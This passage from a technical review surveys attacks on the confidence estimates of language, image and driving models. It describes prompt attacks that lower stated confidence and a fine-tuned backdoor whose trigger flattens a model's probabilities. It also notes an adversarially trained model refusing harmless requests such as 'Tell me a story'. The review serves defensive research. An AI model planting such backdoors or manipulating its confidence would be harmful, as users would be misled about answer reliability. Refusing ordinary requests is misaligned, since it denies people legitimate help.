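Obadinma and Zhu use attacks that only lower confidence. They point out that an attacker has less room to raise scores that are already high. In the hospital example, their attacks would send more cases to review. An attack that raises the model's confidence in its wrong answers is more dangerous and needs its own test, particularly with ways of asking for confidence that produce lower scores. The attacks on vision-language models in the last section both raised and lowered confidence, but they altered pixels, and confidence was measured differently.

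These attacks also often change the answer, unlike most image attacks on uncertainty. The attack that replaced, swapped or removed words changed 42 per cent of the right answers and 74 per cent of the wrong ones. In the worst cases it changed every right answer. Galil and El-Yaniv's image attack checked the label after each step and undid any change to it, whereas these attacks are designed only to lower the confidence score, even if the answer changes.

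Formento and colleagues show why lowering a model's stated confidence tends to change its answers. Their attack makes the model answer wrongly by keeping each substitution that lowers its stated confidence in the current answer, until the answer changes. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, this succeeded more often, and with fewer queries, than the best earlier attack that saw only the answers. A confidence score gives the attacker information that the model's provider may have tried to withhold by hiding the probabilities.

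But a high rate of changed answers doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Adding random words about confidence to the system prompt changed 45 per cent of Llama-3-8B's right answers, while its mean confidence fell by only 0.3 points. The model was evidently unsure of many of these answers, or easily distracted. The rate also doesn't show how much accuracy is lost. StrategyQA's questions are yes-or-no, so a wrong answer that changes normally becomes right. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step on StrategyQA, the attack changed 29.5 per cent of its right answers and 85.2 per cent of its wrong ones. If the model had started with 70 right answers out of 100, it would have lost about 21 and gained about 26.

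The natural-sounding triggers on GPT-3.5 came closest to a pure uncertainty attack. They lowered confidence by 6.7 points on average and changed only 6.5 per cent of correct answers. Obadinma and Zhu also report that the largest drops in confidence occurred where the answer changed, but that overall vulnerability did not depend strongly on whether it changed.

### Defences that move the score themselves

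Obadinma and Zhu then tested defences designed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. One defence paraphrases each prompt before the model sees it, to try to break up the trigger. Another, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of the prompt with random character changes and combines the replies. They tested both on Llama-3-8B against the natural-sounding triggers.

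The paraphrasing defence sometimes distorted confidence further. When the model answered medical questions directly, the trigger and paraphrasing together lowered its confidence by 34.5 points, whereas the trigger alone lowered it by at most 14 points on any of the three question sets. On StrategyQA, also with direct answers, paraphrasing prompts that contained no trigger raised confidence by 24.8 points.

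The SmoothLLM defence changed the stated confidence on 71.5 to 100 per cent of the prompts that had no trigger, depending on the question set and the way of asking. On medical questions with step-by-step reasoning, it lowered confidence by 11.4 points without any attack, which is more than the natural-sounding triggers did on average. It resembles the randomised smoothing used for images, but Llama-3-8B had not been trained to tolerate the noise, which disturbed the score the defence was supposed to protect.

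Two filters for suspicious text, one of which measures how improbable the wording is, let most of the successful triggers through. Unlike adversarial training, none of these defences changes the model itself.

### A backdoor in the probabilities

An attacker who can fine-tune a model can manipulate its confidence more precisely. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, built a backdoor that leaves the model's uncertainty normal unless the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger makes the model spread probability almost evenly over the possible answers, while the answer it would have given anyway remains the most probable.

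They used multiple-choice questions with six options. First they recorded the answers of the unaltered model. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 questions, half of them with the trigger, to minimise

L = λ · KL(even distribution ‖ model's distribution with the trigger) + cross-entropy on the recorded answers

The first term flattens the probabilities when the trigger is present, and the second preserves the answers. If the preferred option has a probability of 0.20 and the other five have 0.16 each, the answer stays the same, but the entropy is 1.79, close to the maximum for six options. The target resembles that of the Mirage attack, in which a lender trains its model to be uncertain about a chosen group. Here the attacker can choose after training which questions will look doubtful, by adding the trigger to them.

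On a type of task not used in the fine-tuning, the simplest trigger raised uncertainty on every question for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2 per cent of questions for Yi-34B. Accuracy changed little. The backdoor also worked on medical exam questions with four options, although with Mistral-7B it succeeded on only 57.2 per cent of them. An attack counted as successful if uncertainty rose by any amount, so these percentages don't measure the size of the increase.

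The defences tested on Mistral-7B had little effect. Further fine-tuning on 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100 per cent, and a method that removes improbable words reduced it only to 98 per cent. Zeroing the 20 per cent of parameters with the smallest magnitudes reduced it to 76.8 per cent.

This is the clearest case of a language model's uncertainty changing while its answer stays the same. But the attacker must alter the model before the victim uses it, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who can only write prompts. It also covers only multiple-choice questions. Zeng, Jin and colleagues note that the right amount of uncertainty is harder to define for longer text, because varied wording can also be a sign of creativity.

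### An instruction to sound certain

An attacker may be able to manipulate confidence by adding an instruction to the prompt, without a search or a backdoor. Bakman and colleagues tested how well 19 uncertainty estimates separated right from wrong answers, with and without an instruction before each question that was meant to cause over-confidence. They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 maths problems. An automated search chose the instruction's wording for GPT-4o-mini.

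The instruction made many of the estimates less useful, and measures based on token probabilities degraded most on GPT-4o-mini. Measures based on agreement among replies degraded less. This may be because an instruction can make each reply sound more decisive without giving the model the missing knowledge, so the replies still disagree when the model is guessing.

Random typos and earlier conversation did little harm to most of the 19 estimates. This is consistent with Obadinma and Zhu's results, because their attack tried many typos and kept the ones that lowered confidence.

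Agreement between replies did better, but that result may not hold against an attacker who targets agreement. Bakman and colleagues used one fixed instruction for each model and did not try to make the replies agree on a wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner beat the dropout detector by forcing this kind of agreement.

### False context and confident errors

Many applications place retrieved documents or earlier messages in the prompt. If an attacker can alter those, the model may give the same false answer every time it is asked. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested this on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They took 3,000 questions with supporting passages, had another model insert plausible errors into the passages, and collected 15 replies to each question with no passage, the correct passage and the false one.

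Models answered most questions correctly nearly every time when given a correct passage, but got many of them wrong almost every time when given a false one. Zhou and colleagues then looked at questions that a model mostly answered correctly without a passage but mostly got wrong after reading the false one. They computed the model's epistemic uncertainty from its raw scores, as in evidential learning, and found that it stayed low on these questions. Many of these wrong answers would probably have passed an uncertainty threshold.

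The low uncertainty is partly reasonable. If a passage in the prompt falsely states that a drug is safe in pregnancy, the model can have very little uncertainty about what the passage says but no evidence that it is true. The estimate then measures how well the answer fits the prompt, while the user takes it as the chance that the answer is right. Asking ten times or grouping the replies by meaning wouldn't help, because all ten replies would depend on the same false sentence.

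*Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), by contrast, found that attacks inserting false information between the user and the model raised three probability-based measures of uncertainty. The measures differed enough between right and wrong answers to help detect successful attacks. Uncertainty rose most when the attack pushed the model most explicitly towards a wrong answer. An explicit instruction to answer wrongly conflicts with what the model has learned, which may spread its probabilities, while a plausible passage creates less visible conflict. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also used different models and measures.

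Zhou and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a probe like those in the last section. The probe detected wrong answers better than the uncertainty scores did, but it has not been tested against attacks that target it.

Newer models sometimes warn that they are unsure when a prompt contains misleading statements. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (May 2026) examined how models respond to such statements. On questions where certainty was low, and a warning was therefore appropriate, GPT-4o avoided choosing an answer or signalled low confidence in 37 per cent of cases. Llama 4 Maverick did so most often, in 69 per cent, and versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek fell between the two.

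### Rewordings that preserve the meaning

Another group of attacks rewords a question without changing its meaning to try to cause a hallucination, which is a false or unsupported statement. These attacks don't measure confidence, but they affect how reliable a confidence score can be. Sharma and colleagues describe SECA, a 2025 attack on multiple-choice questions that searches equivalent wordings for one that makes a chosen output more probable. If that output is a wrong answer, a confidence score based on its token probability would also rise.

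In August 2026, Sharma and colleagues adapted several such attacks to models that answer from retrieved documents. The attacker could reword the question but not change the documents. Across ten models, the rewordings often made the replies less faithful to the documents, reducing faithfulness by up to 50 per cent for GPT-5-mini. Two of the attacks pushed the model towards replying that it could not answer, although it still had the relevant documents. This resembles an under-confidence attack, with the low confidence stated in words. A hospital would see such a reply as one more case for a person to handle.

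A system can catch some errors by rewording a question and comparing the answers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that a model makes confidently under every equivalent wording from errors that at least one other wording corrects. If one wording of a question about Australia's capital produces "Sydney" and nine others produce "Canberra", the system will detect the disagreement, but it will detect none if all ten produce "Sydney". An attack that depends on one particular wording may therefore fail against a defender who rewords every question, while false context can affect all the wordings at once. However, Obadinma and Zhu's results show that rewording can shift verbal confidence even without an attack.

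### Evidence from newer models

Direct attacks on stated confidence appear to have been tested only on models from 2024 or earlier, so the drops above should not be taken as estimates for a model of late 2026. Recent studies do measure how stable and informative confidence is in newer models, many of which are reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before answering.

Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, tested four reasoning models in September 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Verbal confidence and agreement among rephrased questions gave little or no improvement over simply repeating the question. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce replies that earn a high reward R. In their account, the trained model's probability for a line of reasoning t is

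π(t) ∝ π₀(t) · exp(R(t)/β)

where π₀ is its probability before this training and β controls how close the model must stay to it. If an answer starts with a probability of 0.5 and earns a reward of 1 while every other answer earns 0, its probability rises to 0.73 with β = 1 and to 0.98 with β = 0.25. The training can thus make repeated answers agree even when the model has no better reason to be certain.

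To counteract this, Biéchy and colleagues asked harmless questions in forms borrowed from jailbreaks, which made the replies more varied. The best form reduced the ECE by an average of 15.8 per cent compared with repeating the question, while the strongest existing method reduced it by 3.1 per cent. Their aim was to improve calibration, but the result also shows that changing a prompt without changing the question can shift the measured confidence of recent models, which is the first thing an attacker would need to do.

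Other results from 2026 give mixed signals about verbal confidence:

- In January, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found it fairly stable under ordinary changes to the prompt. Stability averaged 0.99 when the wording of the request for an answer changed and 0.91 when the request for a confidence score did. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable.
- In February, *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that confidence barely distinguished right from wrong answers in a reasoning model, with an AUROC of 0.57. The paper suggests that writing a long justification raises confidence whatever the quality of the answer.
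- In March, *Certainty robustness* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones. Claude was nevertheless extremely susceptible to a user who contradicted it.

An attacker can also target a model's written reasoning. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) suppressed or inserted certain phrases in models' reasoning and found that this caused their confidence to change. *Chatter Attack* (November 2026) used a prompt-based attack to keep a small reasoning model's token uncertainty high late in its reasoning, when it would normally fall. The aim was to waste computation by prolonging the model's self-doubt.

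## Would adversarial training protect the uncertainty of generative models?

Obadinma and Zhu did not try adversarial training as a defence for language models. Whether it would help depends partly on whether Ledda and colleagues' argument still holds for text. They assume that each training input has one correct label out of two, that the attacker changes a continuous input within a budget, and that the entropy of one output is the uncertainty that matters. Most of these assumptions fail for text. Language models also usually undergo adversarial training for a different purpose, to make them refuse harmful requests.

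### Many right next words

A language model predicts the next token, so it is formally a classifier with one class for every token in its vocabulary. For each prediction, the training text supplies one label, the token that follows, although other tokens would often have been just as good. After "The scan shows a", the next word could be "small", "round" or "benign".

In one respect this suits the theory. Its pull towards higher entropy works only on ambiguous inputs, which are rare among CIFAR-10 photographs but common in text. The difficulty is the number of classes. The two-class derivation lets the attacker lower the correct class's probability by a fixed amount β. For m plausible next words with true shares z(k), the same steps give

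α(k) = β + (1 − mβ) · z(k)

With β = 0.1, shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.52, 0.31 and 0.17, so the model is more cautious than it should be. With ten or more plausible words there is no solution, because each would need a probability above 0.1 and the total cannot exceed 1. The extra caution also depends on how the attack works. If the attacker could halve any word's probability instead, the loss would rise by ln 2 whatever the model predicted, so the best prediction would be the true shares, as in ordinary training.

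The training loss also implies a looser cap on entropy for text. The cap was 2.53 for 1,000 classes in the earlier example, and it rises to 3.62 for a vocabulary of 50,000. Small shifts in token probability also compound over a reply. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.95, the whole reply has a probability of 0.36, and lowering each to 0.90 reduces this to 0.12.

Finally, the theory assumes unlimited data to remove epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. A long passage of text almost never occurs twice, so a language model has to generalise from similar passages, and some of this uncertainty remains.

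### Sure of the meaning, unsure of the word

Even if adversarial training stabilised the entropy of each token, users might care about a different kind of uncertainty. Suppose the hospital's language model describes two scans, the first showing a benign lesion and the second a malignant one.

| Scan | Probabilities for the first token | Token entropy | Meaning of the full reply | Entropy over meanings |
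|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | "Benign" 0.30, "The" 0.25, "This" 0.25, "No" 0.20 | 1.38 | always "benign" | 0 |
| Malignant | "Benign" 0.97, "Malignant" 0.03 | 0.13 | nearly always "benign" | 0.13 |

For the benign scan, the model spreads its probability over several ways to begin the reply but puts nearly all of it on one diagnosis. An attacker who made one opening much more likely than the others would cut the token entropy from 1.38 to almost zero and do no harm. For the malignant scan, the token entropy and the entropy over diagnoses are both low, but the answer is wrong.

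Averaging over tokens can also hide damage. In a ten-token reply with an entropy of 0.05 per token, an attacker might give "benign" and "malignant" a probability of 0.5 each at the token that names the diagnosis. That token's entropy rises to 0.69, but the average rises only to 0.11. A narrow span for average token entropy is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis is stable.

Verbal confidence is different because the score is part of the reply. Training that kept the whole reply the same under attack would also keep the score the same, provided the training examples included requests for a score.

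### Moving embeddings instead of words

The assumption of a continuous, bounded input fits language models better, because researchers can attack the model's internal representation of the text instead of the words themselves. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and gradient search works on these vectors as it does on pixels. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) let each embedding move by a small distance, scaled to the average size of the model's embeddings, and searched for ten steps. An earlier method, R2D2, searched for actual words to append to the prompt. It needed 2,565 forward passes through the model for each example, and training with it took about 300 times as much computation as training with the embedding attack.

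Protection against shifted embeddings largely carried over to real prompts in tests on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, even though a shifted embedding need not correspond to any real word. One of the attacks, PAIR, uses a language model to keep rewriting a harmful request until the target complies. It succeeded 10 per cent of the time against a Zephyr-7B model trained on shifted embeddings and 40 per cent of the time against the R2D2 version. Fine-tuning another model in the same way but without the perturbations did not improve its protection. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between losses under embedding attacks and under word-based attacks, but their p-value is consistent with a sample of only four models.

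*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers some theory to explain the carry-over. It studies a simplified transformer that learns regression tasks from examples in its prompt, and proves an upper bound on the model's error when the prompt is attacked. The bound tightens as the embedding perturbations used in training grow. But both the theory and the experiments were meant to explain resistance to jailbreaks, not the stability of confidence.

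### Training a model to refuse

The training examples of Xhonneux and colleagues pair a harmful request x with a refusal y, always "Sorry, I can't do that", and a harmful reply h. The inner search looks for the perturbation δ that makes h most probable. The outer step then minimises, in simplified form,

−ln p(y | x + δ) + ln p(h | x + δ) − ln p(ordinary reply | ordinary prompt)

The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely under attack. The last term preserves the model's usefulness but contains no perturbation, so the loss does not train the model to keep its answer to a medical question, or its confidence in that answer, stable under attack. The desired response to a harmful request is also unambiguous, so the theory's reason for expecting more caution does not apply, and the loss pushes the model towards near-certain refusal.

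Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations instead. The version described in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) perturbs the embeddings and three later layers, and its training again contrasts harmless replies with harmful ones. Newer methods broaden the attacks used in training but keep the same aim. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) provokes a wider variety of harmful replies, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the hardest adversarial examples.

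Researchers in this field judge a defence by whether it reduces successful jailbreaks without making the model less useful. In their main results, Xhonneux and colleagues report attack success, scores on general benchmarks and refusals of harmless requests, but not calibration. Of these measures, refusals of harmless requests come closest to measuring under-confidence. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but complied with a politer version. For the user, this has the same effect as an under-confidence attack, although the defence causes it.

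A closer analogue of adversarial training for image classifiers would search for perturbations that make the right reply less probable. Xhonneux and colleagues left this to future work, though they note that an early study of latent adversarial training used an untargeted attack of this kind.

### Calibration after adversarial training

Some of the clearest measurements come from text classifiers. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa, a language model that does not generate text, to label film reviews as positive or negative. This two-class task is close to the case the theory covers.

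After ordinary training, the classifier had an accuracy of 89.0 per cent and an average confidence of 97.1 per cent. After adversarial training on embeddings, accuracy was 88.2 per cent and confidence 97.6 per cent. The theory predicts that confidence should fall. The small increase is within the variation between training runs, but the classifier showed no sign of the under-confidence seen in most of the RobustBench image models. When an attack replaced words in the reviews with synonyms, adversarial training raised accuracy from 20.4 to 26.7 per cent, but average confidence changed little, from 86.0 to 87.3 per cent.

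Generative models used as classifiers can remain confident when they are wrong. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) tested language models as fake news detectors in nine combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the articles in another style pushed accuracy towards or below chance in all nine, while the models stayed confident and their ECE rose sharply. These models had no adversarial training, so the result shows the need for a defence but not whether adversarial training would work.

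*Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) reports that calibration worsened after adversarial training on embeddings. ECE rose from 0.142 to 0.157 on question answering, from 0.109 to 0.128 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 0.088 to 0.103 on sorting texts by topic. Yet the uncertainty estimate became slightly better at picking out errors, with AUROC rising by about 0.01 on each task. This would fit the pattern in image models, where calibration and ranking can move in different directions. But these figures are very weak evidence, because the paper names neither its models nor its datasets, and its main proof replaces a maximum with a smaller average, which invalidates the upper bound it claims.

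Training models to handle rewording has given more encouraging results, although it does not search for the worst-case wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models, which check text for harmful content, to give consistent scores to different wordings of the same text. ECE fell by 35 to 40 per cent for one family of models, and another family that was already well calibrated remained so. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) offers a possible reason, linking poor calibration to sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. It also finds that sampling answers over several paraphrases improves calibration.

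However, sensitivity can also be useful. In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) perturb a model's final internal activations and use its reaction to predict whether the answer is right. Across four language models, this reduced ECE by about 55 per cent compared with the best earlier method. The method relies on right and wrong answers reacting differently, so adversarial training that made them equally stable could stop it from identifying wrong answers.

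### Robustness that disappears after rescaling

The film-review experiments also showed that a badly calibrated model can look robust when it is not. An attacker who replaces words needs to see which replacements lower the model's confidence. If the raw scores for "positive" and "negative" are 3 and 0, the confidence is 0.953. A replacement that lowers the first score to 2.5 reduces the confidence to 0.924, so the attacker keeps it. If the model multiplies its scores by ten, the same replacement changes them from 30 and 0 to 25 and 0, and the confidence falls by about 0.00000000001. In the number formats that most models use, both confidences round to exactly 1, so the attacker cannot tell that the replacement helped. Dividing the scores by a very large number also hides the effect, because every confidence stays close to 0.5. Neither kind of scaling protects the label, because an altered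 text that reverses the order of the original scores also reverses the order of the scaled ones.

Some forms of adversarial training accidentally make models extremely over-confident. Raina and colleagues traced this to a step that rescales gradients to a standard size during training. The table shows accuracy under the synonym attack. In the last column, the attacker corrects the model's confidence before attacking.

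| Model | Standard attack | Attack after correcting confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.4% | not needed |
| Ordinary training, scores scaled up | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Danskin descent, an adversarial training method | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| Embedding adversarial training with rescaled gradients | 64.5% | 25.2% |

To make the correction, the attacker divides the raw scores by a temperature T, chosen to best fit a set of labelled texts. The attacker then searches for adversarial texts on this adjusted copy and submits them to the original model. Fitting T this way works less well when the model is extremely under-confident, but the attacker can instead try different temperatures and keep the one that makes the attack most successful. Raina and colleagues recommend such a check in every test of robustness.

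The same problem could make a measured uncertainty span too narrow, as obfuscated gradients probably did for Kang2021. A study of language models would therefore need to search on a rescaled copy of the model and then measure the uncertainty on the original.

Raina and colleagues also found that training with a temperature of 200 raised accuracy under the synonym attack from 21.4 to 31.5 per cent, an improvement that remained after the check. The high temperature forces the model to produce raw scores that are further apart, which should make it extremely over-confident in use unless someone rescales the scores.

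### A common cause of fragility and hallucination?

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, argue that adversarial fragility in image models and hallucination in language models have a common geometric cause. If so, a defence against one should affect the other. They borrow the mathematics of the uncertainty principle in physics, which limits how precisely a particle's position and momentum can both be defined. The input takes the place of position, and the gradient of the loss takes the place of momentum. After weighting inputs by their squared loss, so that hard cases count most, they derive

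Δm · Δp ≥ 1/2

Δp is the spread in the model's sensitivity to input changes, and Δm is the thickness of the band of hard cases, adjusted for any correlation between input and gradient. In this account, training an image classifier narrows the band, so the sensitivity has to grow and the model becomes fragile. Hallucination is the opposite extreme, in which the prompt constrains the reply too weakly.

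The inequality is valid, but it holds for any sufficiently well-behaved loss function, including that of an untrained network. It also does not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If one model's loss is a hundredth of another's on every input, it does better on hard cases, and it is also less sensitive because its gradients are a hundredth of the size. The inequality still holds, because the weights depend only on relative losses, and Δp includes a term that compares the gradient with the loss and so does not shrink.

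The image experiments tested a training method that masks the pixels where input and gradient interact most. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 kept 77.6 per cent accuracy under a standard attack at 8/255, but only 1.3 per cent when the attack used a different loss. An attacker can choose the loss, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 1.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues see this gap as evidence of separate channels of vulnerability, but it also resembles the false robustness that Raina and colleagues describe.

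A penalty on the spread of the raw scores, together with other changes, raised the second figure to 43.3 per cent, but accuracy under a third attack was 36.9 per cent. A model trained with TRADES kept at least 42.3 per cent accuracy under all three attacks. The penalty also tends to lower confidence, so the rescaling check would be useful here too.

Zhang and colleagues gave 500 maths problems to one language model with 7 billion parameters. Before the model answered, they measured how closely the prompt's embeddings aligned with their gradients. Weak alignment predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.694. A simpler measure, the margin between the model's raw scores, reached 0.685, with an almost identical confidence interval. The improbability of the prompt's wording was nearly as informative, since its AUROC of 0.35 becomes 0.65 when the score is reversed.

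These results support a modest warning signal for hallucination, but they do not show that hallucination and fragility have a common cause. Showing that would require an experiment that changes the supposed cause in one model and observes the effect on both. Such an experiment could test Zhang and colleagues' prediction that training that ties prompts more tightly to particular replies may reduce hallucination but make language models more fragile.

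### Image generators

Image generators differ from classifiers even more than language models do. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step t, a network receives the noisy image x(t) and predicts the noise e that it contains. Training usually minimises the squared error

‖e − ê(x(t), t)‖²

An image generator does not output class probabilities from which to compute entropy. One way to estimate its uncertainty is to generate several images from the same input and calculate the variance of each pixel. For the prompt "a dog", most of this variance is intended variety. When the model restores a blurred photograph, high variance marks details that the photograph does not determine. Disagreement between separately trained networks can indicate epistemic uncertainty, as it does for classifiers. An over-confidence attack would make the restored images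 agree on an invented detail, and an under-confidence attack would make them differ where the photograph is clear.

With squared error, the two-class argument gives the opposite prediction. Suppose a pixel is white (1) in 90 per cent of the images that fit the input and black (0) in the rest. Ordinary training leads the network to predict the average, 0.9. If an attacker can move the prediction m by 0.1 away from the right value, the expected loss becomes

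0.9 · (1 − m + 0.1)² + 0.1 · (m + 0.1)²

Under adversarial training, the expected squared error is lowest at m = 0.98, so the prediction moves from 0.9 towards the more common outcome. The usual classification loss would instead move it to 0.82, towards greater caution. This calculation covers one pixel and is weak evidence about a complete generator, but it means that we cannot use the under-confidence of robust classifiers to predict what adversarial training would do to a diffusion model.

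There is little experimental evidence, and it is indirect. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) attacked detectors that identify AI-generated pictures by measuring how accurately a diffusion model rebuilds each picture. The attack used full knowledge of the system to compute gradients through the reconstruction and the detector together. Detectors that did well on unaltered pictures were highly vulnerable to it.

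The reconstruction error is somewhat like an uncertainty estimate because it reflects how familiar an image is to the diffusion model. The result suggests that an attacker could manipulate other quantities computed from such a model, perhaps including the variance between generated images. But the attack aimed to change the detector's output, so it did not test uncertainty in generated images or whether adversarial training would protect it.

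## What happens to uncertainty estimates under attack in autonomous driving?

Driving systems rely heavily on networks that classify pixels and objects, so they are closer to the original experiments than text or image generators are. The main difference from medicine is that a car's software has to act on a high uncertainty estimate within a fraction of a second, by braking, steering or asking the driver to take over, while a hospital can leave an uncertain scan for a radiologist.

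A conventional driving system works in stages. Perception finds the road and the objects on it, prediction forecasts how the objects will move, planning chooses a path, and control operates the steering and brakes. An attacker can target the uncertainty estimates at several points.

| Where | Uncertainty estimate | Over-confidence attack | Under-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | entropy of each pixel's class | an unfamiliar object passes as clear road | clear road looks doubtful, so the car slows |
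| Object detection | confidence in each object, variance of its position | a false or misplaced object looks certain | a real object falls below the detection threshold |
| Trajectory prediction | probabilities of several paths, or spread of positions | the planner leaves too little room | the planner brakes or keeps waiting for a gap |
| Fallback decision | overall confidence | the car carries on when it should slow or hand over | needless braking, handovers or calls for help |

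*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) combines several of these uses in a simulated car that can query a model in the cloud. The planner widens obstacles whose position is uncertain, and the car queries the model only if resolving the uncertainty would improve its planned path. This rule should weaken a crude under-confidence attack, since uncertainty about an object far from the path would not trigger a query. But an attacker could target objects that affect the path, and queries from many cars at once could exhaust the cloud's capacity.

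Low confidence is usually the cautious outcome in a hospital, but it can be dangerous in object detection. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives an example from a simulation of adverse conditions, with no attacker. The car needed 25.55 metres to stop, but at that distance its detectors had negligible confidence in a stop sign. Their confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 metres and reached the required 0.75 only at about 12.55 metres, too late for the car to stop in time. An attacker who lowered confidence in the sign could cause the same delay in clear weather.

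### Doubt at the edges of objects

Segmentation, which gives every pixel a class, is the task closest to classification. In 2023, Ledda and colleagues attacked a segmentation network on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. The photographs include cars and people, but they are not road data. They added dropout to the network, an older design called a fully convolutional network (FCN), and measured each pixel's variance over 100 random passes. The attack budget was 2/255.

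Without an attack, uncertainty was high along the edges of objects and where the network had missed part of one. The minimum-variance attack reduced the overall variance but did less at the edges. Ledda and colleagues suggest that this is because the predicted class has to change abruptly there. They therefore designed an attack that forces one class c on every pixel ω:

minimise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: −Σ ln p(ω, c), summing over all pixels ω

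When c was the background, the attack reduced both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty across the whole image. Forcing a wrong class instead changed a large region but did not reduce uncertainty as much. These results come from two example images, without figures for the whole dataset.

Unlike most uncertainty attacks on classifiers, this one changes the prediction. It removes an object from the segmentation map, so the uncertainty at the object's edge disappears too. In driving, the equivalent would be a map that labels a cyclist as road, with low entropy where the cyclist is. A rule that slows the car when entropy is high would not be triggered.

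The version Ledda and colleagues published in 2026 compares the FCN with an adversarially trained model, again on Pascal VOC. The attack budget was 8/255, and they measured uncertainty as the entropy averaged over each image's pixels, which can be at most 3.04 with 21 classes. The FCN's mean uncertainty span was 2.64, or 87 per cent of the maximum, while the robust model's was only 0.25, or 8 per cent. Over-confidence attacks reduced the FCN's uncertainty to zero, and under-confidence attacks raised it above 2.5 for almost every image.

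The robust model also resisted the one-class attack. When the attack failed to change the labels, uncertainty rose instead of falling, so Ledda and colleagues had to combine it with the stabilizing attack, which leaves the edges uncertain. Resistance to label changes may therefore protect uncertainty more directly in segmentation than in classification, because an attacker who cannot relabel an object has trouble lowering the uncertainty around it.

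The tenfold difference in span probably overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the robust model also has a much newer design (UperNet with a ConvNeXt-T backbone). The attack may also have been too weak. The robust model comes from *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023), which found that existing attacks severely overestimated the robustness of segmentation models. *TsallisPGD* (2026) explains that applying projected gradient descent to every pixel separately converges slowly, and introduces an attack that shifts its effort between pixels with different confidence levels. This attack had the best average rank against both ordinary and adversarially trained models on two street-scene and general datasets and Pascal VOC. Both papers study attacks on the labels, but a search for extreme entropy also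 has to divide its effort among many pixels.

Averaging over pixels is also a problem for driving, because a model's average span can be small even if an attacker can change the uncertainty of every pedestrian. In a street image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, a pedestrian 60 pixels wide and 150 high covers about 0.4 per cent of the area. With 19 classes, the maximum entropy is 2.94, and an attacker who raised the entropy of the pedestrian's pixels from zero to that maximum would raise the image's average by only 0.013.

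Even without an attacker, modern segmentation models are often miscalibrated, as *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) notes. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) addresses this with a form of adversarial training that targets the uncertainty itself. An attacking network searches for perturbations that make the segmentation model confident but wrong about a pixel, or uncertain but correct. The segmentation model then learns to raise its uncertainty on the wrong pixels and lower it on the correct ones. Tying uncertainty to error at each pixel is closer to what a car needs than a small average span.

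### Entropy as an alarm

Some researchers use uncertainty to detect attacks on driving systems. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) studied five networks on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from German cities. They computed each pixel's entropy and two similar measures, averaged them over the image, and passed the averages to a small classifier that separates clean images from attacked ones. One version used the full entropy map instead of the averages.

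The average detection accuracy was 89.36 per cent, with the best threshold chosen for each case. This is impressive for a method that needs only the network's output, but the method would be hard to use as an alarm in a car. One test allowed a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, which at 20 images a second would mean about one false alarm every second, unless the system waited for several detections in a row before sounding the alarm.

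The detector was weakest where the attack produced a confident result. For example, attacks that took repeated small steps away from the correct labels often led the network to predict only a few classes, with low entropy over large connected areas. This resembles the one-class attack that Ledda and colleagues designed to remove uncertainty. Maag and colleagues tested many attacks on the labels but none on the entropy, and they assumed that the attacker did not know the detector. Carlini and Wagner's results with image classifiers suggest that such a detector could fail against an attacker who knows it.

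*Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) has a similar limitation. It added false points to data from LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, but spread them evenly over the area instead of placing them to reduce the uncertainty. It measured uncertainty with MC-dropout. A network trained only on clean data became much less certain, which could serve as a warning. A network also trained on false points kept its high accuracy.

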